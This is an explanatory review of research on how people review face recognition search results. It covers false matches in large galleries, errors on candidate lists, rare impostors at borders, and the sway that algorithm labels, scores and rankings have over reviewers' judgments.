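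Examiners could gain the rest of their skill from long practice under a mentor, who gives them the feedback that passport officers lack. The experiments with pairs make this plausible, since weaker matchers improved after working with stronger ones. But those pairs were students who spent an hour together, which is very different from an apprenticeship, and none of these studies tested examiners before and after their apprenticeships.

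To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to test applicants before hiring and then randomly assign people of equal ability to three groups. The first would train under a mentor who gives regular feedback. The second would learn the written method and have as much time per case as the first, but no mentor. The third would do ordinary reviewing. All three groups would take tests with new photographs every six months, some with a few seconds per pair and some with no time limit.

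If recruitment explains examiners' accuracy, successful applicants would score like examiners on their first day, and the groups would stay level. If the method explains it, both groups that learned the method would soon outscore trainees who had not, mainly when they had plenty of time. If mentoring helps further, the mentored group would keep improving after the group that learned only the method had stopped. Several agencies would have to pool their trainees to make the groups large enough. They would also have to keep testing people who quit, because otherwise the average would rise whenever a weak trainee left.

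## Errors in choosing from a candidate list

People who practice on single pairs of faces prepare for an easier task than reviewing search results. Two strangers paired at random usually differ in age, sex, coloring or face shape, so almost anyone can tell them apart. Search software filters out these obvious mismatches and shows the reviewer only the few faces that look most like the probe image.

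### How many strangers pass the threshold

If a search uses a threshold, simple arithmetic gives the number of wrong faces to expect:

expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate

Suppose a gallery holds one million photographs, and the threshold lets through one in every 100,000 comparisons between different people. A search for someone who is not in the gallery will then produce about 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false matches. The algorithm correctly rejects the other 999,990 or so photographs, and the reviewer sees only the ten it could not reject.

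A stricter threshold shortens the candidate list, but a search of a large gallery can still return many false matches. Testers often set commercial algorithms to allow one false match per million comparisons, according to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. At that rate, a search of the gallery of about 49 million photographs that Michigan used in the Williams case would still yield about 49 false matches.

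This calculation assumes that the false match rate was measured on comparisons like those in the search. A rate measured on clear photographs may not hold for a blurred probe, and one measured on random pairs is too low when the gallery contains many people of the same sex, age and race as the person in the probe. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. The result is also an average over many searches. Someone with a common type of face may have 30 lookalikes in the gallery, while someone with an unusual face may have none. The formula also counts photographs, not people, so three pictures of one lookalike count as three false matches.

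Many police searches have no threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, but they select for similarity just as strongly. If the software picks the eight most similar faces from a million, it selects 1 in every 125,000. In the Glasgow test, each different-person pair used the most similar face from only about 300.

Argueta and colleagues measured how much closer the best lookalike gets as a gallery grows. They took police photographs of eight Black men and used the ArcFace algorithm to find the most similar stranger in each of three galleries of Black men's photographs. They scored likeness by cosine similarity, which increases as the directions of two templates get closer, up to a maximum of 1. The best lookalike averaged 0.18 in a gallery of 500, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of about 24,000. With only eight men, the difference was statistically reliable only between the smallest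 and largest galleries, and the largest came from a later release of the photographs. But other research they cite also found that the scores of the best-matching strangers rise as a gallery grows, while the scores of true matches stay about the same.

### Eight lookalikes from a million passports

In their 2015 study, White and colleagues measured how people handle lists of such lookalikes. They copied the search that Australia's passport office runs to catch applicants who already hold a passport in another name, and used real application photographs of people who had consented to research. For each applicant, Cognitec software picked the eight most similar photographs from a gallery of more than a million.

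On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring of the eight faces with a photograph from the applicant's previous application. They then shuffled the positions, which also removed any influence a ranked order might have had on the reviewer. Participants had to choose the matching face or answer that the applicant was not on the list.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists, with no time limit on any one list.

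| Applicants | Age at application | Average time between photographs | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 40–47 | 9.7 years | 45.1% |
| Adolescents and young adults | 14–22 | 6.3 years | 41.1% |
| Children | 6–13 | 6.2 years | 39.0% |

People usually misjudge 10% to 30% of single pairs of strangers' faces, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, but the students were wrong more than half the time on these lists.

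Choosing at random among the nine possible answers would have scored 11%, so the students clearly got some information from the photographs. But answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, which is higher than the students' average for any age group, without ever catching a fraudulent applicant. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's usefulness.

The age of the photographs explains some of the errors. In the 1999 experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people chose from ten studio photographs taken on the same day and got about 30% of answers wrong. The adult passport photographs were taken almost a decade apart. But White and colleagues point out that aging makes it harder to find the right person only when that person is on the list. It cannot explain why the students also did so badly on lists that didn't include the right person. They attribute those errors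 to the software, which could find much closer lookalikes among a million photographs than earlier experimenters could find by hand in small collections.

An unexpected result from White and colleagues fits this explanation. When they later sorted the applicants by ethnicity, they found that participants in their second experiment had judged 52.3% of lists correctly for non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% for Caucasian ones. The other-race effect would predict the opposite, since the participants were mostly Caucasian. But about three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more Caucasian faces to search for lookalikes. The algorithm may also have been worse at finding close lookalikes for non-Caucasian faces. The study cannot separate these explanations, but either would mean that the candidates the software chose affected accuracy more than the participants'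 familiarity with a group did.

### Overlooking the right face and choosing a wrong one

On a target-absent list, the only possible error is a false alarm, in which the reviewer selects someone. On a target-present list, the reviewer can either miss the target by answering "not there" or select the wrong person.

The consequences of each error depend on the purpose of the search. If a passport reviewer misses the applicant's earlier photograph and selects no one, a fraudulent application goes through. If the reviewer selects a different face instead, the office still investigates the right applicant, though it starts with the wrong name. In a police search, selecting the wrong face leads detectives to an innocent person even though the culprit's photograph was on the list.

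The students found a smaller share of the children than of the adults because they more often missed the right face and more often selected a wrong one. One of the researchers later wrote, in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), that the average participant chose the wrong person 40% of the time. If that figure covers all the lists, at least three quarters of the errors were wrong selections and the rest were misses. A reviewer shown eight faces that closely resemble the person sought seems more likely to accept a wrong one than to reject them all.

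The second experiment compared passport staff with untrained people. Each participant judged 180 lists and had at most 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The reviewers used this software at work and had been in their jobs for an average of 8.2 years, yet they did no better than untrained people. The examiners investigated cases the reviewers flagged, and some gave evidence in court.

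The examiners' advantage came from rejecting wrong faces. Their false alarm rate was 25 percentage points lower than that of untrained people. When the applicant was on the list, they chose the wrong face 20 points less often, and so found the right one 18 points more often. But they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else did. An agency that passes its lists to examiners should therefore expect fewer false accusations but about as many misses.

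Because only seven examiners were tested and their scores varied, the true average for similar examiners could plausibly lie anywhere between about 53% and 85%. The 18-second limit may also have lowered their scores, since examiners normally work slowly. Among all the passport staff, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the same test to seven super-recognizers, who averaged 76%. This was much better than the students' 46% but not reliably different from the examiners' 69%.

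### Longer lists

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the reviewer more wrong faces to consider. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested this trade-off with inexperienced people and then with experienced facial reviewers who worked for the Australian government. Argueta and colleagues report that the experienced reviewers' lists had 10, 50 or 100 faces.

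In both groups, people given lists of 100 faces chose the wrong person more often and were less likely to find the target when that person was on the list. They also took longer and were less confident in their answers.

False alarms rise with list length because every added face is another chance to make a mistake, but they rise more slowly than they would if people judged each face separately. Naser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people wrongly accepted 15% of different-person pairs. Ten independent decisions at that rate would produce at least one false alarm on 80% of target-absent lists (1 − 0.85¹⁰). When people saw ten faces together, they chose someone on only 37% of such lists. They probably compared the candidates with one another and accepted at most the best match. The pairs may also have used closer lookalikes than the average face among the ten.

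The drop in hits needs a different explanation, because the right face is just as visible on a long list. One possibility is that a longer list is more likely to include someone who looks more like the probe than the target's own old photograph does. Another is that people get tired or lose track before they reach the right face. Response times in Heyer and colleagues' study may help explain the drop. Accurate answers tended to come quickly, whereas people who searched without success ended up guessing, often wrongly.

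An easy list produces answers that are both fast and correct, so speed can accompany accuracy without causing it, and agencies should not take this as a reason to hurry reviewers. Facial examiners even need time to show their advantage when comparing pairs of faces. Agencies would do better to treat long hesitation as a warning and send any candidate chosen after a long search to a second person who does not know the first reviewer's answer.

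Heavy use of this kind of software might still make people more accurate. Fitzgerald's lecture slides from March, *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026), attribute to Heyer's study an error rate of 19% for 150 novices. For 99 professional reviewers, the slides give rates of 24% for those with a daily workload of 1 to 10, 18% for 11 to 50 and 10% for 51 or more. Fitzgerald does not specify whether these rates come from candidate lists or, if so, how long the lists were. The rates also conflict with the results for the Australian passport reviewers, who checked about 60 lists a day and were no better than students. Managers may give the most face work to staff who are already good at it, which would produce lower error rates at higher workloads without any learning.

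How closely the faces resemble the probe matters more than how many there are. Naser and colleagues tested 180 untrained people on lists of 50, the number that Italy's national police system always returns. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it among the 50, and could open a side-by-side comparison at any time. They were right on 56% to 67% of the lists, depending on the screen layout, which is better than White's students did with only eight faces. The tasks differ in several ways, but an important one is that all ten of the Italian lists came from a pool of 500 images, many of them computer-generated, while White's software selected from more than a million real photographs.

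Screen layout also affected false alarms. On target-absent lists, participants raised them 28% of the time with a grid of several faces, 41% with four faces in a column, and 40% with one face at a time. The grid's advantage over single faces was only borderline. A grid may help because seeing several people who look like the probe reminds the viewer that resemblance is common. Participants who opened more side-by-side comparisons also chose more wrong faces, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.22). As with Heyer's slow answers, the extra checking may have been a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of the errors.

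An agency that chooses a list length has to consider the software and the reviewer together. The right person can go unfound in two ways. The software may leave the target off the list, which testers count in the false negative identification rate. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* defines this rate as the share of searches for people in the gallery in which the right photograph falls outside the top ranks or fails the threshold. The reviewer may also fail to choose a target who is listed. The share of targets found is therefore:

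targets found = share that the software lists × share of listed targets that the reviewer picks

In an invented example, a list of ten contains the target in 90% of searches, and the reviewer picks a listed target 70% of the time, so the search and reviewer together find 63% of targets. If a list of 50 contains the target in 94% of searches but the reviewer picks a listed target only 65% of the time, they find 61%. The longer list makes more work for the agency and leads to fewer correct identifications, and it may also produce more false alarms.

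For a rougher estimate of the whole system's accuracy, White and colleagues suggested halving an algorithm's benchmark score, since people judged about half of their lists correctly. But their figure for people includes lists without the applicant, where the right answer is to choose nobody. The calculation should use only the hit rate, with a separate false alarm rate for lists without the applicant.

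### Why a better algorithm can make review harder

The software in White's experiments is now old. In a test published in 2014, which used 1.6 million police photographs, it placed the right person among the top eight candidates about 90% of the time. Modern algorithms are much more accurate, so their lists might seem easier to review.

Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024) found the opposite when they compared how well people reviewed candidate lists from older and newer algorithms, according to Argueta and colleagues. With the newer algorithms' lists, people picked the right person less often when that person was present, and correctly rejected the list less often when that person was absent.

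The likely reason is that older and newer algorithms make different mistakes. An older algorithm may give two strangers a high score because the lighting or head angle in their photos is similar. A reviewer can see at once that the faces differ, so such a candidate is unlikely to mislead the reviewer. A newer algorithm is better at ignoring lighting and pose, so the strangers it ranks highly more often look like the person being searched for, which makes a reviewer most likely to confuse them.

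Clothier's results cover only the reviewer's part of the search. A newer algorithm also puts more of the right people on the list. In the 2014 test, the leading algorithms put the right person in the top ten for between 80% and 97% of targets. If reviewers pick out 60% of the targets that the weakest of these algorithms lists, the search finds 48% of all targets. If the best algorithm's closer lookalikes reduce the reviewers' hit rate to 55%, the total still rises to 53%. The search would find more people with the best algorithm unless the reviewers' hit rate fell below about 49%.

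When the person is not in the gallery, there is no such gain to offset the harm. If the newer algorithm fills the list anyway, it only supplies more convincing wrong candidates. A department that replaces its software but still returns a fixed number of faces could solve more cases and also accuse more innocent people.

A threshold can prevent some of these errors. A more accurate algorithm separates the scores of true matches more clearly from those of strangers, so an agency can set a stricter threshold without losing as many true matches. In a gallery of a million, reducing the false match rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would cut the expected number of wrong faces from ten to one, and many searches would return nobody. The few strangers who remain would tend to be the closest lookalikes. Edakoth and colleagues found that people's ability to detect such false matches depends on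 the algorithm and how strict its threshold is.

Many police searches run without a threshold. In these searches, the balance between extra identifications and extra accusations depends largely on how often the person in the probe image is in the gallery.

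## How rare matches and rare impostors change errors

The share of comparisons that show the same person differs greatly from one job to another, and this changes which errors reviewers risk making. At a border, almost every traveler carries their own passport, so an officer who has accepted hundreds of genuine travelers may also accept the rare impostor. In a database search, true matches may be rare. If the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, but the reviewer may choose one anyway.

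Most face-matching experiments reproduce neither situation, because about half their pairs or lists contain a match, as in the 2015 test of passport staff.

### Missing the rare impostor

People who search X-ray images of baggage miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and in 2014 Papesh and Goldinger reported that it also occurs with faces. Their participants compared a photograph of a face with an ID card and decided, with no time limit, whether the two showed the same person. The share of mismatches they missed roughly doubled when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches instead of half. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the rise as 25% to nearly 50%, while *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*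 (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021) gives it as 20% to 45%.

Papesh and Goldinger warned participants after each wrong answer, told them to avoid errors by deliberating carefully, and let them reconsider their first decision, but none of these remedies made much difference. Participants answered faster when they wrongly accepted a mismatch than when they caught one, which suggests that they had looked less closely. But haste cannot fully explain the errors, since a second chance did not help.

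### A change in leniency

Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found that rare mismatches made people more willing to say "same person" (a change in criterion) but no worse at telling faces apart (their sensitivity was unchanged).

Such a shift is reasonable for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. In an invented example, an officer with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8 and no bias accepts 82% of genuine travelers and 18% of impostors. If one traveler in ten is an impostor, the officer is right 82% of the time. A more lenient officer with the same sensitivity and a criterion (c) of −0.7 accepts 95% of genuine travelers and 42% of impostors, and is right 91% of the time. The second officer makes half as many mistakes overall but lets through more than twice as many impostors. An agency that judges its staff by overall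 accuracy would therefore wrongly reward the second officer.

The leniency is also hard to undo. In three of Papesh and colleagues' experiments, people judged four blocks of 50 pairs, with a batch containing many mismatches inserted midway. By the second block, people who rarely saw mismatches had already become lenient. Only one version of the inserted batch, with 18 pairs, made them stricter afterwards, and the slight improvement had disappeared by the fourth block. An occasional drill is therefore unlikely to keep officers alert for a whole shift.

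Sensitivity may also fall when the photographs are more realistic. *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with students. The photographs were taken on the same day in one experiment, at least six months apart in another and at least a year apart in the third. Rare mismatches made people more lenient in all three. In the two experiments with longer gaps between photographs, sensitivity also varied with the share of mismatches.

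Weatherford and colleagues' 2021 study of people who check IDs at work found that security and bar staff became lenient in the same way as the public. Sensitivity was lower whenever either kind of pair was rare, but part of that drop may come from the calculation. The formula for d′ cannot handle a rate of 0% or 100%, so the researchers replaced perfect scores with imperfect ones, and the adjustment was larger when there were fewer pairs. Someone who rejected all ten rare mismatches was counted as having accepted 20% of them, compared with 4% for someone who rejected all 50 mismatches in the balanced test. The 2020 study also analyzed confidence ratings without this adjustment and still found that people separated the pairs less well when mismatches were rare, so the formula probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

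### Experiments that found no effect

Other researchers have looked for the effect without finding it. Weatherford and colleagues describe an experiment by Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell in which everyone judged 50 pairs of faces, ending with a mismatch. Some people had already seen 24 mismatches and others none, but those who had seen none were no more likely to miss the last one. Weatherford's team objects that the two faces in the final pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches. People who had seen 24 obvious mismatches may have learned to expect obvious ones, which would have hidden any benefit of having seen more mismatches.

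Feedback could also explain the different results. Papesh and Goldinger told participants when they had made an error, whereas Bindemann's team gave no feedback after each pair. When Papesh and colleagues tested this directly in 2018, the share of mismatches affected only people who received feedback. The students in Weatherford's study showed the same pattern with photographs taken at least six months apart, but with the most varied photographs they became lenient even without feedback. These comparisons are rough because each combination of feedback and mismatch rate had only about nine students.

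Border officers seldom learn that they let an impostor through, but they do learn that they wrongly challenged a genuine traveler when that person produces other identification. Their feedback is therefore mostly about being too strict. Such feedback seems likely to make people more lenient than the balanced feedback in the laboratory did, although no experiment described here gave people only that kind.

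Simply knowing that impostors are rare may not have this effect. In their first experiment, Davis and colleagues did not tell participants how many pairs would match and gave no feedback until the end. The 452 people with typical face recognition ability were more likely to reject a mismatch when mismatches were rare, the reverse of the usual effect. Perhaps they expected a balanced test and became suspicious after a long run of matches. The 317 super-recognizers caught mismatches about equally well at every mismatch rate.

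For a second experiment, the researchers recruited 841 people with above-average ability and told them which kind of pair would be more common. These participants correctly rejected 85% of mismatches when mismatches were rare and 86% when the two kinds were equally common. A thesis, *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables*, pooled earlier studies and found no significant effect of the mismatch rate. In a follow-up experiment, telling people the rate reduced the low-prevalence effect.

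An agency should therefore not assume that its officers miss half of all impostors. Officers seem most likely to miss impostors when they have learned from experience that challenging people is usually a mistake.

### An algorithm's advice on rare mismatches

Software could help if it draws attention to the few pairs that do not match. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 160 pairs of men's photographs, chosen to reflect London's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs were mismatches. They told participants that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The algorithm made no errors on these 160 pairs.

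Participants rated each pair twice, first alone and then with the algorithm's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 meant a match, and another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch". Sensitivity rose by about the same amount in both groups. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing each pair twice, although reconsidering did little for Papesh and Goldinger's participants. Nobody reached 100%, even though accepting all of the algorithm's answers would have been enough to do so.

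Participants who saw only the algorithm's label became more willing to answer "same person" within the first 40 pairs, and this carried over to the ratings they made before seeing the algorithm's answer. Those who also saw similarity scores shifted later and less. The scores also helped them judge how far to trust the advice. They changed their ratings less when a score was close to the threshold, whereas the label-only group changed theirs by similar amounts however close the score was.

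Mueller and colleagues conclude that reviewers should always see the score. Their data are stronger evidence that scores reduce leniency than that labels cause it. A third group of 111 people, who judged the same pairs without any algorithm, were more lenient than the group that saw scores but did not differ reliably from the group that saw labels. The study's algorithm was also always right, so the study cannot show what happens when an algorithm accepts an impostor, which is when an agency most needs the reviewer to disagree.

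In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 78 people judged three blocks of 40 face pairs with advice from an algorithm that made mistakes. Mismatches made up 50% of the pairs in one block, 10% in another and 5% in the third. Participants did not know these rates and received no feedback. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, but they leaned toward answering "match" in the two blocks where mismatches were rare.

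This is weak evidence that rarity does no harm. The 5% block contained only two mismatches, and the algorithm's advice was wrong on one of them, compared with two of 20 in the balanced block. The faces also differed between blocks, so one unusually easy or difficult pair could have changed the result.

### When no candidate is right

Reviewers of search results often face the opposite imbalance, with many wrong faces and few true matches. Operators of live face recognition, for example, may have to dismiss a long series of false alerts about passers-by. This imbalance can make people miss true matches. In the second experiment by Davis and colleagues, people who knew that most pairs showed different people accepted only 70% of true matches, compared with 80% in the balanced condition. They also wrongly accepted fewer mismatches, 11% instead of 14%. The researchers recruited the balanced group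 later, so the comparison is not fully randomized. But people randomly assigned to see mostly matches accepted 81% of the true matches, which supports the same conclusion.

In passport work, true matches may be rarer still. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 60 candidate lists a day would see a fraudulent applicant about once every seven working days. Even that applicant's list would contain a true match only if the person already had a passport in another name and the software found it.

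When a list contains no true match, the right response is to reject everyone on it. People did this for about 70% of such lists of ten in the 1999 experiment by Bruce and colleagues, and for about 65% when Megreya and Burton used a live person as the target. In the Italian study by Naser and colleagues, the rate was 72% when several of the 50 faces appeared together in a grid, and about 60% with other layouts. Lists of close lookalikes from a million passports were harder. White and colleagues found comparable error rates on lists with and without the applicant, so untrained people must have rejected only about half of the lists without the applicant.

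Everyone in these studies could answer that nobody matched, so offering a "none of these" option does not alone prevent false selections. But without that option, reviewers would have to pick the wrong person from every list that lacked the target. None of these studies compared lists with and without the option.

Reviewers' expectations may also matter. In the task described in *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition*, viewers have a separate key for "absent", but nobody tells them that half the lists lack the target. Naser and colleagues note that eyewitnesses who see all the candidates together may assume that one of them must be the culprit. A reviewer could make the same assumption about a computer-generated list.

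An agency could tell its reviewers how often past searches have returned no true match. Davis's second experiment suggests that this would reduce false selections but also make reviewers miss more true matches. The experiment used single pairs of faces, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a list of 50 lookalikes.

### How often a selection is right

Even a fairly careful reviewer can be wrong more often than right if the culprit is usually missing from the gallery. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the culprit is in the gallery in 30% of searches. Reviewers pick the culprit on 60% of target-present lists, and pick someone on 40% of target-absent lists. In 1,000 searches:

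- The culprit is on the list in 300 searches, and reviewers pick the culprit in 180 of them.
- The culprit is absent in 700 searches, and reviewers pick someone in 280 of them.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which combines how often something occurs with how reliably people detect it:

share of selections that are right = 180 / (180 + 280) ≈ 39%

The example assumes that the software lists every culprit who is in the gallery. It also leaves out wrong selections on target-present lists. If reviewers make these on 20% of such lists, they add another 60 errors, and only 180 of all 520 selections, or 35%, are right. Reviewers would answer "not there" on 420 target-absent lists and 60 target-present ones, so that answer would be right 88% of the time.

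The next table keeps the reviewers' invented error rates the same and changes only how often the culprit is in the gallery.

| Culprit in the gallery | Selections that are right, ignoring wrong picks on target-present lists | Selections that are right, counting them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of searches | 14% | 14% |
| 30% | 39% | 35% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 62% |

The same reviewer could therefore produce mostly good leads when searching a gallery of local repeat offenders and mostly bad ones when searching for a visitor from abroad. A detective cannot tell how likely a name is to be right from the reviewer's skill alone.

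In the passport case, where at most one applicant in 400 is a fraud, these reviewers would flag about 160 honest people for every 400 lists they checked. No office could investigate that many. Passport staff are presumably much more willing to answer "not there" at work than people in experiments, so they probably miss more of the frauds.

Agencies could measure these errors. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff review at work, which would show how many true matches staff miss. Adding searches for people known to be outside the gallery would show how often staff select a stranger.

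## How the algorithm's labels, scores and ranking sway reviewers

Along with the photographs, reviewers usually see the algorithm's output, which may include the word "match", a similarity score, or a candidate list with the highest-scoring face at the top. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own examination should overrule it. Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, trace concern about this bias to aviation. Automation changed part of a pilot's job from flying the aircraft to watching a system fly it, and people who only monitor a system often fail to step in when it goes wrong.

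An algorithm's answer could mislead a reviewer in two ways. The reviewer might look less carefully at the faces, which would lower sensitivity (d′), or might look just as carefully but demand less similarity before agreeing that they match, which would change only the criterion (c). An agency needs to know which is happening, because shorter shifts might reduce inattention but would not help a reviewer who lowers the standard for a match after seeing the algorithm's answer.

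### Wrong labels on pairs of faces

An officer supervising automated passport gates sees the system's decision about each traveler and may have to watch up to seven gates at once. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, simulated this job with 210 labeled pairs of photographs, 15 of which showed different people. Sixty percent of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved". In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told another 30 that most labels were right but that they should check each pair carefully.

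| Instruction | Pairs | Correct with right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students could not fully ignore the labels even when they tried. Those who checked the labels accepted about half of the different-person pairs labelled "same". At a gate, these pairs would correspond to impostors the system had already cleared.

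In a third experiment, the researchers first built up students' trust in the labels. They removed all wrong labels from the first two thirds of the task and, for the first 70 pairs, told students after each answer whether it was correct. In the last third, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. Officers who watch a gate make correct decisions for weeks might come to rely on it in the same way. But each student saw only one wrongly labeled different-person pair in the last third, so the 39-point drop depends on just 30 judgments. Students also did poorly without wrong labels, correctly rejecting only 40% of the different-person pairs marked "unresolved", perhaps because feedback tends to make people lenient when mismatches are rare.

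### Less attention or a lower standard

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this idea on 376 volunteers and analyzed the responses of 343. Everyone judged the same 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces, and the others also saw a label that supposedly came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, about half of the volunteers shown labels saw "same person" and the rest saw "different people", so differences in their judgments between the two labels could not come from the faces.

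| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The volunteers' criterion differed reliably between the two labels, but their sensitivity did not. They therefore seem to have examined the faces about as well as before, but needed less similarity to judge a pair a match when it was labelled "same person". The change was large enough to move borderline judgments from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

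This is good evidence that a label can bias people without distracting them, but weaker evidence that reviewers keep paying attention at work. Sensitivity was slightly lower with "same person" labels, and the study could have missed a small but real loss of sensitivity. The volunteers also judged only 12 pairs, with no time limit and with labels that were wrong half the time. An officer on a long shift with a reliable system has more reason to stop looking closely.

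Labels swayed volunteers about equally whether they were attributed to a computer or a person. Compared with a "different people" label, a "same person" label raised wrong acceptances by 8.7 percentage points when attributed to a computer and by 8.3 when attributed to a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). Pearson and colleagues found something similar when 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. The advice was right half the time, so someone who ignored it would have agreed with it on 40 faces. On average, people agreed with advice from an AI on 48.4 faces and with advice from humans on 46.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

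People are drawn toward any answer they see first, so "automation bias" may be too narrow a name for what happens in face matching. A first answer also sways colleagues who do a second check. The supervisor in the Williams case, for example, was in much the same position as a reviewer shown a "same person" label.

### Masks, confidence and warnings

The same laboratory repeated the test with digitally added face masks in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022). About 50 people judged labeled pairs without masks, and another 50 judged the same pairs with a mask on one face. Without masks, the criterion differed by 0.21 between the two labels, almost the same as in the earlier study. With masks, it differed by 0.45, and people wrongly accepted 13% of different-person pairs labeled "different people" and 33% of those labeled "same person".

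Masks also lowered accuracy, from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people did not become less confident. On a scale from 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain"), both groups averaged 1.88. Reviewers may therefore not notice when they rely more on the algorithm because they can see less of the face.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people judging masked pairs that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The criterion then differed between the labels by only 0.16 and 0.25, respectively, which suggests that reminding people of the algorithm's errors reduces its influence. However, the people who weren't told its accuracy took part in the other experiment, so the comparison is not fully randomized. In the second experiment, people who saw masked faces were also slightly less confident than a group who saw unmasked faces without labels, so masks may sometimes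 lower confidence.

Changing one's criterion in response to a label is not a mistake in itself. A label from an accurate algorithm is evidence, and a sensible reviewer should use it. Suppose that half of all pairs match, that both kinds of error are equally serious, and that the algorithm's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. Signal detection theory then gives the best difference in criterion between the two labels:

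best difference in c = 2 × ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

Here p is the share of labels that are right and ln is the natural logarithm. Sensitivity in the masked groups was about 1. The best difference would therefore be about 5.9 for labels that are right 95% of the time, which means following the label almost every time. It would be about 1.2 for labels that are right 65% of the time, and zero for labels that are right half the time. Participants changed their criterion far less than the stated accuracy justified, but any change was too much because the labels were actually right only half the time.

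A warning can also make people ignore good advice. In their study of design factors, Kokje and colleagues gave 94 students advice from an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. They described it as 95% accurate, described it as 70% accurate, or gave no figure. The advice reliably improved students' performance when they read "95%" or no figure, but not when they read "70%". Performance did not differ reliably between the three versions, so the experiment gives no clear reason to state or omit the figure.

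### Scores, biographies and rank on candidate lists

A candidate list gives each face a score and position, and some systems also show details about each person. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how 149 members of the public used this information. They used real security camera images of two suspects, and for each suspect they found three similar-looking but presumably innocent men online. Participants could choose one of the three or answer "none of them", which was always correct.

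In one task, the three men had scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, the researchers gave the men biographies in which one had recently been paroled after similar crimes, another had been in prison when the crime took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Participants chose an innocent man 74% of the time with scores and 57% of the time with biographies.

The researchers assigned the scores and biographies to the faces at random, so over many participants the men with a criminal record looked no more like the suspect than the others did. Yet among participants who chose someone, 51% picked the man with the record, compared with 26% for the prisoner and 23% for the Coast Guard veteran. The record must have been the reason people chose him more often.

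Participants rated the men with higher scores as more similar but chose all three almost equally often. On a seven-point scale, the average similarity ratings were 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 for the men with scores of 98, 90 and 84. The man with the score of 98 was also always first on the screen, so his higher ratings could be due to the score, the position or both. In the biography task, the faces stayed in the same places while the biographies changed, so position cannot explain that result.

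No group saw the same faces without the information, so the 74% and 57% figures do not measure how many errors it caused. People often choose wrong faces from lists that show no scores or biographies. Participants also paid little attention, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read. This may explain why about 22 people chose a man who had been in prison at the time.

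The closest test with professionals used fingerprints. In 2012, Dror and colleagues shuffled the candidate lists from a fingerprint search system before giving them to examiners. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners spent more time on the top print and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Pearson and colleagues report that examiners who use such systems also miss more true matches farther down the list.

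These examiners were specialists, so expertise does not seem to stop rank from influencing decisions. Face reviewers may respond differently, but some, like the Michigan examiner, use rank as a guide. That is reasonable when the ranking is genuine, because a good algorithm usually puts the target near the top. It becomes a problem when the target is absent, or when a blurred probe pushes it far down the list.

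### Difficult pairs and an algorithm's real mistakes

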